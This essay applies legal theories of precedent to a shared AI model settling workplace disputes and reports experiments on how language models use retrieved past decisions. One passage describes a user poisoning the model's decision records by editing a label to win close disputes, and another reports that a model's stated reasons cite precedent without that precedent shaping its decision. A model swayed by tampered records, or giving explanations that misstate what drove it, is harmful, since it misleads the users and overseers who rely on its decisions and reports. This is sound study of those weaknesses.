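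Perry first considers a strong fairness principle, on which it is fair to treat like cases the same way and unfair to treat them differently, however the first was treated. This principle would directly justify the Louisiana ruling, but it would also make it fair to execute an innocent person because a court had already executed another. Someone might reply that fairness is only one reason among several and that others outweigh it here. Perry answers, as Alexander does, that the first execution is no reason at all for the second. He adds that if fairness were merely outweighed, it could still justify repeating a mistake when the other reasons were closely balanced.

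Another way to save the strong principle is to limit it to generous mistakes, so that people can demand the benefit of an earlier error but nobody has to suffer from one. But in most civil lawsuits one side's gain is the other side's loss, so any error is generous to one side and harsh to the other. The same is true of opposed requests by definition, so the limited principle doesn't help a shared assistant either.

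Perry himself proposes the weak fairness principle. Under this principle, if you treat the first case correctly, it is fair to treat a like case the same way and unfair to treat it differently. Suppose two people commit the same offense, for which the only correct sentence is four months. One gets four months and the other gets three. The first can't say that four months is too long, but can fairly object to getting more than someone who did the same thing. The weak principle supports that objection and never favors repeating a mistake.

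A court that disagrees with its precedent believes the earlier decision was wrong, but it may be mistaken. A rule of following precedent is therefore not redundant, even though a court should repeat a correct decision anyway.

Perry compares this to a choice between two closed boxes, one holding \$100 and the other nothing. You keep what you find, plus another \$50 if you choose the right-hand box and the money is in it. The left-hand box is worth \$50 on average and the right-hand box \$75. The bonus should decide your choice, even though you receive it only if you would have been right to choose that box without it.

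### How likely must the old decision be to be right?

Let $C$ be the value of deciding correctly and $F$ the value of deciding fairly. A court that departs from precedent gains $C$ if its present view is right. A court that follows precedent gains both $C$ and $F$ if the precedent was right. If nothing else matters, it should follow precedent when

$$\Pr(\text{precedent right}) \times (C + F) > \Pr(\text{present view right}) \times C$$

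If the precedent and the present view are equally likely to be right, the condition reduces to $F > 0$, so any value in fairness is enough to justify following the precedent. If the precedent has a 0.4 chance of being right and the present view 0.6, the condition becomes $0.4F > 0.2C$, so fairness must be worth more than half as much as correctness. The table adds two cases in which the court has more reason to trust its present view.

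| Chance that the precedent is right | Chance that the present view is right | Fairness must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | more than nothing |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | more than half as much as correctness |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | more than twice as much |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | more than eight times as much |

The answer then depends on how likely each decider is to be right. Perry calls two deciders epistemic peers if they are equally likely to be right about a question, which they usually are if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Eight Supreme Court judges heard the Texas case and nine heard the Louisiana case, including seven who heard both. The court deliberated for seventeen weeks each time, and the facts of the two cases were very similar. Perry concludes that the two courts were probably peers and that the later one should have followed the earlier, as it did.

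The formula also covers Marmor's open cases. If both answers are correct, both probabilities equal 1, so following precedent is worth $C + F$ and departing from it is worth $C$. But the formula leaves out Marmor's reasons for letting courts try different answers, so it doesn't refute him.

Perry argues that even someone who gives the weak principle only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true should accept his conclusion, because following precedent is better than departing from it if the principle is true and equally good if it is false. This is correct when the earlier decision and the present view are equally likely to be right, but a slight difference in the odds can defeat the argument. Suppose fairness would be as valuable as correctness but has only that 1 in 1,000 chance of counting. Departing would then be justified if the present view had a 50.03% chance of being right. Peters would also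 deny that the two options are equally good if the weak principle is false, because he thinks it unjust for the order of cases to affect the result. Perry's argument does give order that effect at equal odds, since the earlier case wins because it came earlier.

The argument matters in practice only if fairness is quite important. Perry finds it plausible that fairness is not vastly less important than correctness, but he admits he has no proper argument for this.

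### Is last week's assistant a peer?

Perry also applies the argument to officials, whose position is closer to an assistant's. Jim Robinson and Vincent Hickey spent eighteen years in an English prison for a murder before it emerged that the police had fabricated the evidence. Independent assessors set their compensation and reduced it because of their criminal records. One deducted 10% from Robinson's award and another deducted 25% from Hickey's, although Hickey's record was no worse. Hickey challenged this and lost in the House of Lords, which held that an assessor need not follow an earlier award that he considers mistaken.

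Perry thinks the second assessor should have deducted 10%, because nothing suggested that he was more likely to be right than the first. Perry would also shift the burden of proof, so that once a claimant shows that the cases are alike, the later official has to show that his own judgment is better.

By inference, this favors Ben in the taxi case. If the same model reads the same policy with the same facts, today's reading has only the advantage of being more recent, which last week's reading also had at the time. The two readings are equally likely to be right, so the assistant should pay.

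New information can settle a decision that was evenly balanced. If the manager who wrote the policy explains that "late" means after nine, the first payment was almost certainly a mistake. Fairness then doesn't require the assistant to repeat it for Ben, though he may have a different complaint if he took the taxi because the assistant had paid for Ana's.

A newer model may also break the tie, but only if it is better at this kind of question. Its scores on programming tests are poor evidence of how well it reads an expenses policy. The team could test both models on old disputes whose answers the manager has since confirmed. Until then, Perry's burden of proof suggests keeping the earlier decision.

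The earlier decision can also be more likely to be right. If the assistant read an email last week but has overlooked it this week, it should follow the earlier decision even if fairness doesn't matter.

### Rerunning the old case

Someone can check how consistently an assistant decides a case by giving the model Ana's request a hundred times, with the original facts but without the original result, and counting the answers. A court has no way to run this test on its own decisions. The test matters because a different answer this week may be only the run-to-run variation that Du measured, not a change in judgment.

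Suppose the team has tested the model on disputes with known answers, and its majority answer to yes-or-no questions like this one was right 80% of the time. If most of the hundred runs favor paying Ana, the precedent has a 0.8 chance of being right, and today's refusal is probably a stray answer. The assistant should pay Ben for that reason alone. If most runs favor refusing her, last week's payment was the stray answer. The precedent then has only a 0.2 chance of being right, and fairness would have to matter more than three times as much as correctness to justify following it.

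If the runs split about evenly, the case is close and Perry's tiebreaker applies. There may be one right answer that the model can't find, or "late" may be vague enough that both answers are acceptable. Perry's formula favors following the precedent either way, so the assistant doesn't have to know why the runs split.

An assistant can discover that many apparent disagreements with its earlier self are noise, so it should need the tiebreaker less often than a court does. But the count of answers across runs measures only how the model tends to answer. A model that misunderstands the policy may give the same wrong answer a hundred times, and without the check against known disputes, the count can't be turned into a chance of being right. Perry treats a larger panel of judges as a sign of better judgment because more people can share what they know. A hundred runs of one model don't share insights,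 and they are likely to have the same blind spots.

### When the same person loses twice

In Perry's examples, the two cases involve different people, such as two offenders or two men seeking compensation. The taxi dispute involves the same two people with their places swapped. Ben asks for what Ana received, and if the assistant pays him, each of them has won once. If it refused, Ben would have exactly the complaint that the weak principle supports.

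The room case can turn out differently. Suppose that Ana has a deadline and Ben has the larger group two weeks in a row. The assistant gave Ana the room the first time, but now thinks the larger group should have won. The odds are equal, and Perry's argument favors Ana again. But the comparison behind it is now weak, because if the assistant departs from precedent, Ana can complain only that it treated her better last week, not that it treated somebody else better on the same facts.

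Repeating the decision and switching it also spread the risk of error differently. Suppose one of the two rankings is right, and each is equally likely to be. If the assistant gives the room to Ana again, it has an even chance of being right both times or wrong both times, and if it is wrong, Ben wrongly loses twice. If it switches to Ben, it will be right once and wrong once. Both policies average one correct decision, as in Peters's comparison of checkerboards with outright victory.

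Peters calls it irrational to prefer the checkerboard in order to avoid the worst result. That claim is more plausible for a whole population than for two colleagues, one of whom would bear both errors. If the second clash were between Carla and Dev, following the precedent would carry the same risk of two errors, but a different person would bear each one.

The formula can count this against following the precedent. If the earlier decision is equally likely to have been right or wrong, following it is better by $F/2$, because the assistant gains the value of fairness only if that decision was right. A reason against making Ben lose again therefore outweighs the precedent if it is worth more than $F/2$. That reason doesn't have to be very strong, since $F$ is probably smaller than usual when the same two people are in the same roles.

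Someone who thinks Ben's earlier loss matters could go further and deny that the two clashes are alike, since neither user had lost before last week's decision. If a recent loss should count in Ben's favor, the assistant can treat this week's clash differently without deciding whether last week's decision was a mistake. The maxim can't settle whether a loss should count this way, because it doesn't specify which similarities matter.

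## What is gained by settling a dispute once, and what by judging each afresh?

Peters grants that precedent has good consequences. Many of them come from what people do once they know that a decision will stand, whether or not it was right.

### Planning and reliance

Suppose everyone on the team knows that the assistant ranks a client deadline above a larger group. Ana has a deadline on Friday, so she can invite her client to a Thursday meeting before she asks for the meeting room. Ben can see that he would lose, so he moves his meeting to Wednesday. If the assistant instead judges every clash afresh and gets 80% of them right, Ana runs a one-in-five risk of having to cancel if she invites her client early. She will probably wait for the decision, so the team loses the benefit of planning early even in weeks when the assistant decides correctly.

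Decisions also become harder to reverse as people build on them. Choosing American spelling for the handbook would have taken no extra work on the first day, but switching now would mean editing every finished chapter again.

Ben has a complaint about his taxi based on reliance, separate from any complaint about equality. Suppose he would have taken a \$3 bus, but took a \$30 taxi because the assistant had paid for Ana's at the same hour. If the assistant refuses to pay, he is \$27 worse off for having trusted its earlier decision, even if the manager has since explained that "late" means after nine. The assistant could pay for rides taken before the explanation and apply the nine o'clock reading from then on. Courts occasionally do something similar when they overrule a precedent for future cases only.

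This argument is somewhat circular. Waldron points out in *Stare decisis and the rule of law* that the value of constancy is a reason not to overturn precedents lightly, but that it presupposes a practice of making them. Ben can reasonably rely on Ana's payment only if the assistant usually follows its earlier decisions. If the team had known that the assistant judged every claim afresh, he would have taken the bus. The assistant should therefore make clear which of its decisions people can rely on.

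### Ending the argument

Lawyers distinguish precedent from res judicata, the rule that the same parties cannot bring the same dispute back once a court has finally decided it. A shared assistant needs some version of this rule more than a court does, because asking again costs almost nothing. Suppose the right answer to a request is no, but the model mistakenly agrees 20% of the time. Someone who asks in five separate conversations has a chance of getting at least one yes of

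$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

Du measured variation from run to run, so this is a realistic worry, at least in close cases. A decision about this Thursday's room should therefore stand unless somebody brings new facts, even if the assistant disregards it next week.

Precedent also discourages people from reopening the general question. If the assistant decides afresh every week whether deadlines or group size matters more, Ana and Ben have a reason every week to write longer messages and recruit colleagues to support them. Once the assistant has settled the question, that effort gains them less. But some of the lobbying moves to the first dispute, because a decision that will govern fifty weeks matters far more than a decision about one.

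How hard people fight over the first decision depends on what it settles. Ana and Ben would both have a lot at stake if it gave Ana the room every Thursday. If it established only that deadlines come first, and each of them had the deadline about half the time, neither would gain much over the year. A salesperson who always has a deadline would still lobby hard for that rule, so the assistant should be wary when the person arguing for a rule would nearly always benefit from it.

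### Does precedent restrain the decider?

Waldron lists disciplining judges among the usual arguments for stare decisis. If the assistant has recorded that deadlines come first, and then gives the room to a senior colleague with no deadline, anyone who compares the two decisions can see the inconsistency. Without a record, the colleague's seniority could influence the result without anyone noticing.

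Schauer reports in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that most empirical studies find precedent rarely determines how US Supreme Court justices vote, although their opinions cite it constantly. Schauer counts Justice Potter Stewart among a few exceptions. Stewart dissented in 1965 when the Court struck down a ban on contraception. Eight years later he joined the majority in *Roe v. Wade*, which established a right to abortion, largely because he had come to accept the earlier ruling as binding. A record of past decisions therefore does little to keep later ones consistent unless someone checks them against it.

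Precedent may do more to discipline the first decision. People become more careful when they worry about setting a precedent, and Waldron builds on this by asking what the first judge owes to later ones. He argues that she must base her ruling on a general norm. This demand differs from treating like cases alike, since it applies even when there is no earlier case to compare. The assistant would have to state a ranking before giving Ana the room, and ask whether it would be willing to apply that ranking to Carla and Dev.

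### Treating unlike cases alike

Schauer accepts that a court sometimes faces exactly the same question twice. When he wrote in 2018, a case about whether a US state could ban all abortions would have raised the question that *Roe* answered in 1973, though the Court has since overruled *Roe*. Usually the new case differs in some way that could matter. A court that follows precedent then decides that the similarities count and the differences don't, even if some of them are relevant. Schauer compares this to pass/fail grading, in which excellent and barely adequate work get the same grade even though the teacher can tell them apart.

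He uses this account to support the legal scholar Randy Kozel, whose book *Settled Versus Right* (2017) defends stare decisis in the Supreme Court as a second-best way to coordinate. The justices disagree with one another and with their predecessors, so if each follows her own view, the law will shift as the Court's membership changes. Deferring to earlier decisions makes the Court more consistent across judges and over time, and Kozel believes that its public legitimacy depends on this consistency.

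In one respect, the argument for following precedent is stronger for an assistant than for a justice. A model whose answer varies from run to run often lacks the kind of considered conviction that a justice gives up when she follows a precedent she dislikes. A newer model that reads policies better is more like a new justice with views of her own, so it does lose something by following precedent.

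Schauer's picture is also more demanding than the reason model, which lets the assistant distinguish a case whenever a new factor favors the losing side. A team moves toward Schauer's picture when it agrees on the relevant factors in advance. Suppose the list contains deadlines, access needs, group size and earlier bookings. Dev's visitors have traveled from another city, which is a good reason to give him the room, but travel isn't on the list, so Carla gets the room because of her deadline. The team accepts a worse decision that day so that everyone can predict how the rule will apply.

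### Where rules go wrong

Settling a dispute once with a general rule can be a mistake. Aristotle is the source of the maxim that like cases should be treated alike, but in the same work, the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he explains why general laws need correcting. He argues that a law has to use general terms, and that on some subjects no general statement is right in every case. He attributes this to the variety of human affairs, not to any fault of the lawmaker. The correction, which he calls equity, is to decide as the lawmaker would have if he had been present and known the facts. Aristotle compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

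Suppose a burst pipe floods the open office on a Thursday. Ben's group of nine has nowhere else to meet, while Ana has a deadline but could easily work from home. The team didn't think about floods when it agreed on the list of factors, and applying the list strictly would serve none of the team's purposes. A sensible list would let the assistant depart from it, or at least ask the team, when a case is clearly outside what the team had in mind.

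A less obvious problem is that the first case may be unusual. Imagine 50 clashes between a deadline and a larger group. In 40 of them the group should win because the deadline can easily move, and in the other 10 the deadline should win. If one of those 10 happens to come first, the assistant can decide it correctly and still go wrong 40 times by following it. If a typical case comes first, following it produces 10 errors. With the first case picked at random and decided correctly, the expected number of errors is

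$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 40 = 16$$

An assistant that judged each clash afresh and erred 20% of the time would make only 10 errors on average. Distinguishing between cases would reduce the 16 errors, provided the assistant noticed which deadlines could move. The danger of ignoring real differences may be greater than the example suggests, because people are more likely to bring a dispute to the assistant when something about it is unusual.

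People also adapt to a rule once they know it, which can help or harm. If earlier bookings win, colleagues book earlier, which makes everyone's week easier to plan. If deadlines win, Ben may ask his client to name a date he doesn't need, or describe a vague target as a deadline. If the team pays for taxis from eight, some people will stay until eight to get one. Judging each case afresh gives people less to exploit, though they can still learn what kind of message tends to persuade the model. A team that wants a fixed rule should base it on factors that are hard to fake, such as the time of a booking.

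### Fifty like cases

When an early decision is wrong, following it repeats the mistake. Suppose the team has 50 clashes that really are alike, and the assistant has a 20% chance of deciding any one of them wrongly.

If it decides each one independently, the expected number of errors is $50 \times 0.2 = 10$. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically falls from that average, is

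$$\sqrt{50 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 2.8$$

If it decides the first one and then follows that decision, it makes either no errors or 50. The average is still 10, because there is a 20% chance of 50 errors, but the standard deviation is now

$$50 \times \sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = 20$$

An assistant that judges each case afresh will make between 5 and 15 errors about 95% of the time and will almost never make zero, while one that follows its first decision will make none 80% of the time.

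Neither settling once nor judging afresh is better for every dispute. If the errors all fall on the same people, 50 errors are probably more than five times as bad as 10, because a person who is wrongly refused every week may give up on the assistant or the team. That favors judging afresh, or choosing at random. For the handbook, settling once is better. Even if British spelling was the wrong choice, a book with 50 British chapters is better than one with 40 American chapters and 10 British ones.

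The figure of 2.8 also assumes independent errors, which is doubtful when one model reads the same policy 50 times. If $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in any two cases, the standard deviation becomes

$$\sqrt{50 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \times (1 + 49\rho)}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 14.3, most of the way to 20. An assistant that follows precedent therefore loses less protection against a run of errors than independent judges would by doing the same.

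### What happens when someone finds the mistake

So far the assistant has followed a bad decision to the end, whereas a court can overrule one. Suppose that each time the assistant repeats a wrong decision, there is some chance that somebody notices and proves the mistake, after which it decides all the remaining cases correctly. It never abandons a correct precedent. If $d$ is the chance of discovery each time, the expected number of errors is

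$$0.2 \times \frac{1 - (1-d)^{50}}{d}$$

| Policy | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each case afresh | 10 | 2.8 |
| Follow the first decision, no discovery | 10 | 20 |
| Follow it, 2% chance of discovery each time | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| Follow it, 10% chance | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| Follow it, 50% chance | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Even a small chance of discovering a mistake gives precedent a lower average error rate, because a correction carries over to every later case. An assistant that judges each case afresh can also discover a mistake, but if it gives past decisions no weight, the next case still has a 20% chance of error. If it carries the correction forward, it has started to follow precedent.

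The table is too kind to precedent in one way, because people can also talk an assistant out of a correct decision. Let $d$ still be the chance that the assistant overturns a wrong precedent in any given week, and let $f$ be the chance that it overturns a correct one. Following precedent then produces fewer errors than fresh judgment only if

$$\frac{d}{f} > \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 4$$

Overruling precedents improves accuracy only if wrong ones are more than four times as likely to be overruled as correct ones. An assistant that overrules a precedent whenever a fresh reading disagrees with it is judging each dispute afresh. Its ratio is exactly four, because a fresh reading has an 80% chance of correcting a wrong decision and a 20% chance of reversing a correct one.

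Schauer makes the same point about courts without the arithmetic. A precedent has no force if a court can overrule it for reasons no better than those it would have needed to decide the other way originally. The assistant should therefore ask for evidence that separates wrong decisions from correct ones better than another reading does. The manager's explanation of "late" meets that standard, but a long and eloquent complaint from the person who lost does not, because losers complain about correct decisions too.

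How often people find mistakes depends partly on the assistant's design. Ben can't challenge a decision if he never sees the reason for it. A team that makes precedents binding should keep the record open to everyone and review it on a fixed date, particularly for disputes whose losers have little reason to look into them.

### When is it cheaper to decide in advance?

Besides errors, Waldron counts among the drawbacks of precedent the effort that lawyers and courts put into finding past decisions and arguing over what they mean, which they could have spent on the merits of the dispute. Deciding afresh takes effort too, and Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist, compares the effort each approach takes in *Rules versus Standards* (1992).

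Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. A rule gets its content before people act, like a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, while a standard gets much of its content afterward, when a court decides whether someone's speed was excessive. Rules take more work to write because somebody has to work out the answer in advance, but standards take more work to use, because everyone who plans around one has to predict the answer and every court has to work it out.

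In a simple version of the comparison, $R$ is the extra cost of writing the rule, $r$ is the cost of each use of the rule, and $s$ is the cost of each use of the standard. For $n$ uses, the rule is cheaper when

$$n > \frac{R}{s - r}$$

Suppose six colleagues each spend 20 minutes agreeing on a rule for sharing a room, or 120 minutes in total. If the rule cuts their combined time on each clash from 12 minutes to 2, they recover those 120 minutes after 12 clashes, or about three months if they clash weekly. For a dispute that will probably never recur, such as who presents at a particular conference, writing a rule would waste the team's time.

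A rule is useful even when there is no dispute to settle. Ana benefits from it each time she checks whether she could have the room, even if nobody else wants the room. Kaplow stresses that people consult the law far more often than courts apply it, which strengthens the case for deciding common questions in advance.

He also warns against comparing a crude rule with a subtle standard. A rule can include exceptions for wheelchair users and floods and still be a rule, if the team writes them down beforehand. Each exception makes the rule more work to write, so exceptions for rare events may not be worth including.

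Precedent falls between the two. The first court works out what a standard means, and its answer becomes a rule for everyone who comes later. This suggests the assistant should put more effort into a first decision than the dispute alone deserves. It might ask both users for their reasons and check what other colleagues would think of the ranking, even if the dispute is over a room that will be free again in an hour.

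An assistant can judge a dispute afresh with much less time and money than a court can. But Ana and Ben still have to explain themselves each time, and a faster decision doesn't help Ana plan a meeting she has to arrange a week ahead.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies make the same choice between rules and judgment for all their users at once. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes a few hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from a larger number of defaults, which they can. The company's reasons for writing so much down resemble the practical case for precedent. Defaults let people anticipate what a model will do, specific guidance reduces variation across similar prompts, and publishing the rules means the company has to make any change openly.

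OpenAI doesn't expect smarter models to make the guidance in its Model Spec unnecessary, because many questions about values have no answer that everyone accepts. It compares the Spec to a written constitution, which can't cover every case and needs explicit rulings to fill the gaps.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and gave judgment a more prominent place. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can judge well in situations their instructions don't address. The change is limited. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new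 examples have obvious answers and so don't show a model what to do in hard cases. Easy disputes likewise make poor precedents because they don't show how to settle hard ones.

Anthropic leans further toward judgment in the constitution for its Claude models. In announcing it, the company grants that specific rules can make a model more predictable, transparent and testable. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the most serious dangers, such as helping with a bioweapons attack. In other cases it prefers to explain its reasons, because a model can apply a rule badly in a situation nobody anticipated or follow it too rigidly. This reasoning is close to Aristotle's argument for equity.

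The revised Model Spec limits how far a model should take that argument. Aristotle's judge works out what the lawmaker would have said and acts on it. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec lets GPT consider what someone might want on reflection and raise it with them, but not treat its prediction as a decision they have already made. The same approach applies to instructions from developers. A court can't easily ask the legislature a question mid-case, but an assistant can usually message the manager. When the office floods, the assistant should ask the team about the exception if there is time, and act on its own guess only if there isn't.

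### Two users at the same level

None of this guidance settles a clash between Ana and Ben. Anthropic's announcement lists three kinds of principals, whose instructions Claude acts on: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and end users. Ranking these groups doesn't help when both people are end users. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) similarly ranks instructions in a "chain of command" and puts all user messages at one level. When two messages at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one.

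That rule makes sense for one person who changes her mind. If a model applied it to two people who share a conversation, Ben could take the room from Ana by writing after her, and she could take it back by writing again. OpenAI almost certainly didn't intend this, and probably didn't have shared conversations in mind when it wrote the rule. A team can avoid the problem if the developer's instructions, which outrank any user's, explain how to settle conflicts between users.

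The same version gives the assistant's own messages no authority and says they should not influence how the model interprets higher-level principles. This rule seems meant to stop people from manipulating a model, since the other examples include messages that order it to ignore its instructions. But it also means last week's decision about the room doesn't bind the assistant merely because the assistant made it. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 revision left the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

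The revision does add guidance on memory. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explains that a model should not store a one-time request as a lasting preference unless the user describes it as one. A preference the model has inferred from context also should not override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. Ana's request for the room last Thursday therefore doesn't give her a standing claim to Thursdays, and the assistant's recorded guess that she prefers them can't override Ben's explicit request.

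If a team wants precedents to bind, someone with the authority must tell the assistant to follow them. The instruction could require it to apply recorded room decisions unless a new factor from the agreed list favors the other side, and to ask before departing from one for any other reason. KIberblick describes a similar example from the Spec, in which an agent pays invoices automatically but checks with the user first if a supplier's bank details have changed.

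## What do language models do with past decisions they are shown?

Suppose the team tells its assistant to follow precedents, and the model can see the record of last week's decision when Ana and Ben clash over the room again. The team is assuming that the model will read the record roughly as a court would, by comparing the facts and asking whether the old reason still applies. Experiments in 2026 found that a model can instead repeat the recorded outcome, or react to the old facts in a way nobody intended.

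### A refund for ten minutes of hot water

Yao and colleagues, in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, varied the outcomes of past cases separately from their facts. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and Apple's warranty, and wrote 310 refund, warranty and claim requests. They kept 65 close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved one to three times out of four.

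For each request they also wrote near-copies with a few details changed. Some clearly qualified under the policy (strong cases) and others clearly did not (weak cases). The model saw the policy, the request and three near-copies, each labeled with the recorded decision, APPROVE or DENY, or left unlabeled. The instructions told it to apply the written criteria, and nothing told it to follow past decisions.

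In one request, a guest has booked an apartment for five nights, and the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The guest reports this on the first day, with a video, and stays. The host says the tank is small and refills in an hour. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work, but not minor inconveniences.

The weak cases were a shower head that sprays slightly to one side, hot water that ran out because the guests left the tap on for an hour, and a complaint made without evidence three weeks after checkout. In the strong cases, the host canceled the day before, there was no hot water for a whole winter stay, or there was no running water at all. DeepSeek decided the request six times in each condition.

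| Past cases shown | Approvals out of six |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Weak cases labeled DENY | 0 |
| Weak cases labeled APPROVE | 6 |
| Weak cases without labels | 6 |
| Strong cases without labels | 0 |

Changing one word in each record turned six refusals into six approvals. The last two rows are stranger, because the guest did better next to people with weak claims than next to people with strong ones. DeepSeek described the hot water as a listed amenity that didn't work when the other claims were weak, but called the same problem a minor inconvenience when they were strong.

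### Following the label

The next table gives DeepSeek's approval rates across all 65 requests. Without any past cases, it approved 51.5%.

| Past cases shown | Labeled DENY | Without labels | Labeled APPROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cases | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |
| Strong cases | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

The label effect $L$ is the average gain from changing DENY to APPROVE while the facts stay the same:

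$$L = \frac{(40.0 - 6.4) + (76.7 - 32.1)}{2} = 39.1 \text{ points}$$

The effect was positive under all nine policies. It also appeared on requests to which DeepSeek usually gave the same answer. When Yao and colleagues ran the requests 34 more times without past cases, DeepSeek approved 41 of the 65 either less than 25% or more than 75% of the time, and the label effect on those 41 was just as large. In a separate test with invented policies, letting the model reason before answering reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

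Warnings reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. A sentence saying that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly and that decisions should follow the written criteria cut the effect from 39.0 points to 21.8. A flat instruction not to rely on recorded decisions cut it only to 29.1, although the margins of error for the two results overlap.

A court would also follow some of these past decisions. If the company refunded a guest for a crooked shower head, a guest with ten minutes of hot water has an even better claim, so a decider bound by the first decision should approve the second. But refusing the first guest doesn't determine what to do about the second, whose claim is stronger. DENY labels on the weak cases still cut approvals from 58.5% to 32.1%. Neither precedent nor the policy can justify that drop, so the models appear to be copying the labels.

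DeepSeek copied mainly from cases that resembled the request. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the label effect fell to 6.3 points, which Yao and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. But a shared assistant's recurring disputes are near-copies of one another, so this result offers little reassurance about them.

Errors in past decisions also carry over into new ones. Yao and colleagues stored 780 past cases, used a keyword search to choose three for each request, and then reversed every stored label. DeepSeek's decisions moved 24.9 points toward the wrong labels. If anyone in a channel can edit the assistant's notes, Ben could improve his chances in the next close dispute by changing one word in the record of the last one.

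### When a strong case hurts the next claimant

Yao and colleagues repeated the swaps with three Claude and three GPT models. Many of the original strong cases, such as the canceled booking, qualified on some other ground, so they also wrote a second set of near-copies that changed only the disputed point. The facts effect in the table is approval beside unlabeled strong cases minus approval beside unlabeled weak ones. An asterisk marks an average they could not distinguish from zero.

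| Model | Label effect, original set | Label effect, second set | Facts effect, original set | Facts effect, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4* | −3.6* | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
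| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8* | +2.3* | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1* | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

Four of the seven models followed the labels. Opus and Sol, the largest in their families, showed no positive effect, and Sol moved slightly away from the labels in the second set. An average effect near zero can combine increases for some requests with decreases for others. In the second set, APPROVE labels raised Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

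The facts effect was negative in all six Claude and GPT models, with both sets. Yao and colleagues offer two explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. The model may use the strong cases to work out what a good claim contains, and then identify what the new request lacks. Or the strong cases may raise the standard the model applies, as a brilliant job candidate can make the next one look ordinary.

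The two effects can nearly cancel. With accurate records, DeepSeek approved 40.0% of requests shown beside strong cases labeled APPROVE and 32.1% of those shown beside weak cases labeled DENY. Both rates are below the 51.5% it approved with no past cases, so accurate records of easy decisions made it stricter whether those decisions were approvals or denials.

Correctly labeled cases did not help the largest models either. When the search supplied them, Opus's agreement with a panel of three human annotators fell by 19.7 points and Sol's by 15.4, compared with showing no cases. The panel was judging close calls, most of which the policy did not directly settle, so a model that disagreed with the panel was not necessarily wrong. The result is still evidence against assuming that more memory leads to better decisions.

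The results suggest that if the assistant's only record describes the week when Ana needed the room to save the team's biggest contract, Ben's ordinary client deadline may look trivial by comparison, even though the recorded rule is that deadlines win. A team could keep records of narrow wins as well as dramatic ones, but Yao and colleagues did not test whether that would help. They also tested only instructions to discount past decisions, so we don't know whether Opus or Sol would follow a precedent if told it was binding.

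### A war crimes appeal

Unlike the refund records, a court's judgment gives reasons. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, now an old model, a simulated appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. In the case, a tribunal has convicted a senior officer of aiding war crimes. The appeal depends on whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help toward those crimes.

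Each participant received an earlier judgment in which the court had ruled this proof either unnecessary, which favors affirming the conviction, or required, which favors reversing it. The officer either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or mocked the tribunal. The designers meant this second difference to be legally irrelevant.

Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations. The table shows the share of decisions that affirmed the conviction, calculated from the differences and effects they report.

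| Precedent and defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favors affirming, sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Favors affirming, unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Favors reversing, sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Favors reversing, unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges affirmed 93% of the time when the defendant was unsympathetic and 56% when he was sympathetic. GPT-4o affirmed 84% and 90% of the time, respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. Changing the precedent lowered GPT-4o's rate from 98% to 76% and the students' from 92% to 60%. The judges' rate rose from 65% to 86%, contrary to the precedent, but this may be an accident of the small sample.

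Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it follows legal rules and disregards everything else. The judges behaved more like legal realists, for whom morality, policy and sympathy also matter. GPT-4o is formalist only in comparison with the judges, because it still affirmed three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent favored reversal. Posner and Saran suspect it is biased toward affirming, which is what appeals courts usually do. The precedent was also persuasive, not binding, so even a strict formalist could have departed from it.

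GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges. Posner and Saran then told it to consider how sympathetic the defendant was. Sympathy still made no detectable difference to its decisions, but the effect of precedent disappeared, even though 89% of its explanations still mentioned precedent. An assistant's statement that it is following a past decision is therefore weak evidence that the decision influenced it.

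They repeated the experiment 14 times with other settings and newer models, up to Gemini 3 Pro. Precedent moved the decisions in the expected direction in 13 runs. Sympathy helped the defendant in three runs, two with Llama 4 Scout and one with GPT-4.1.

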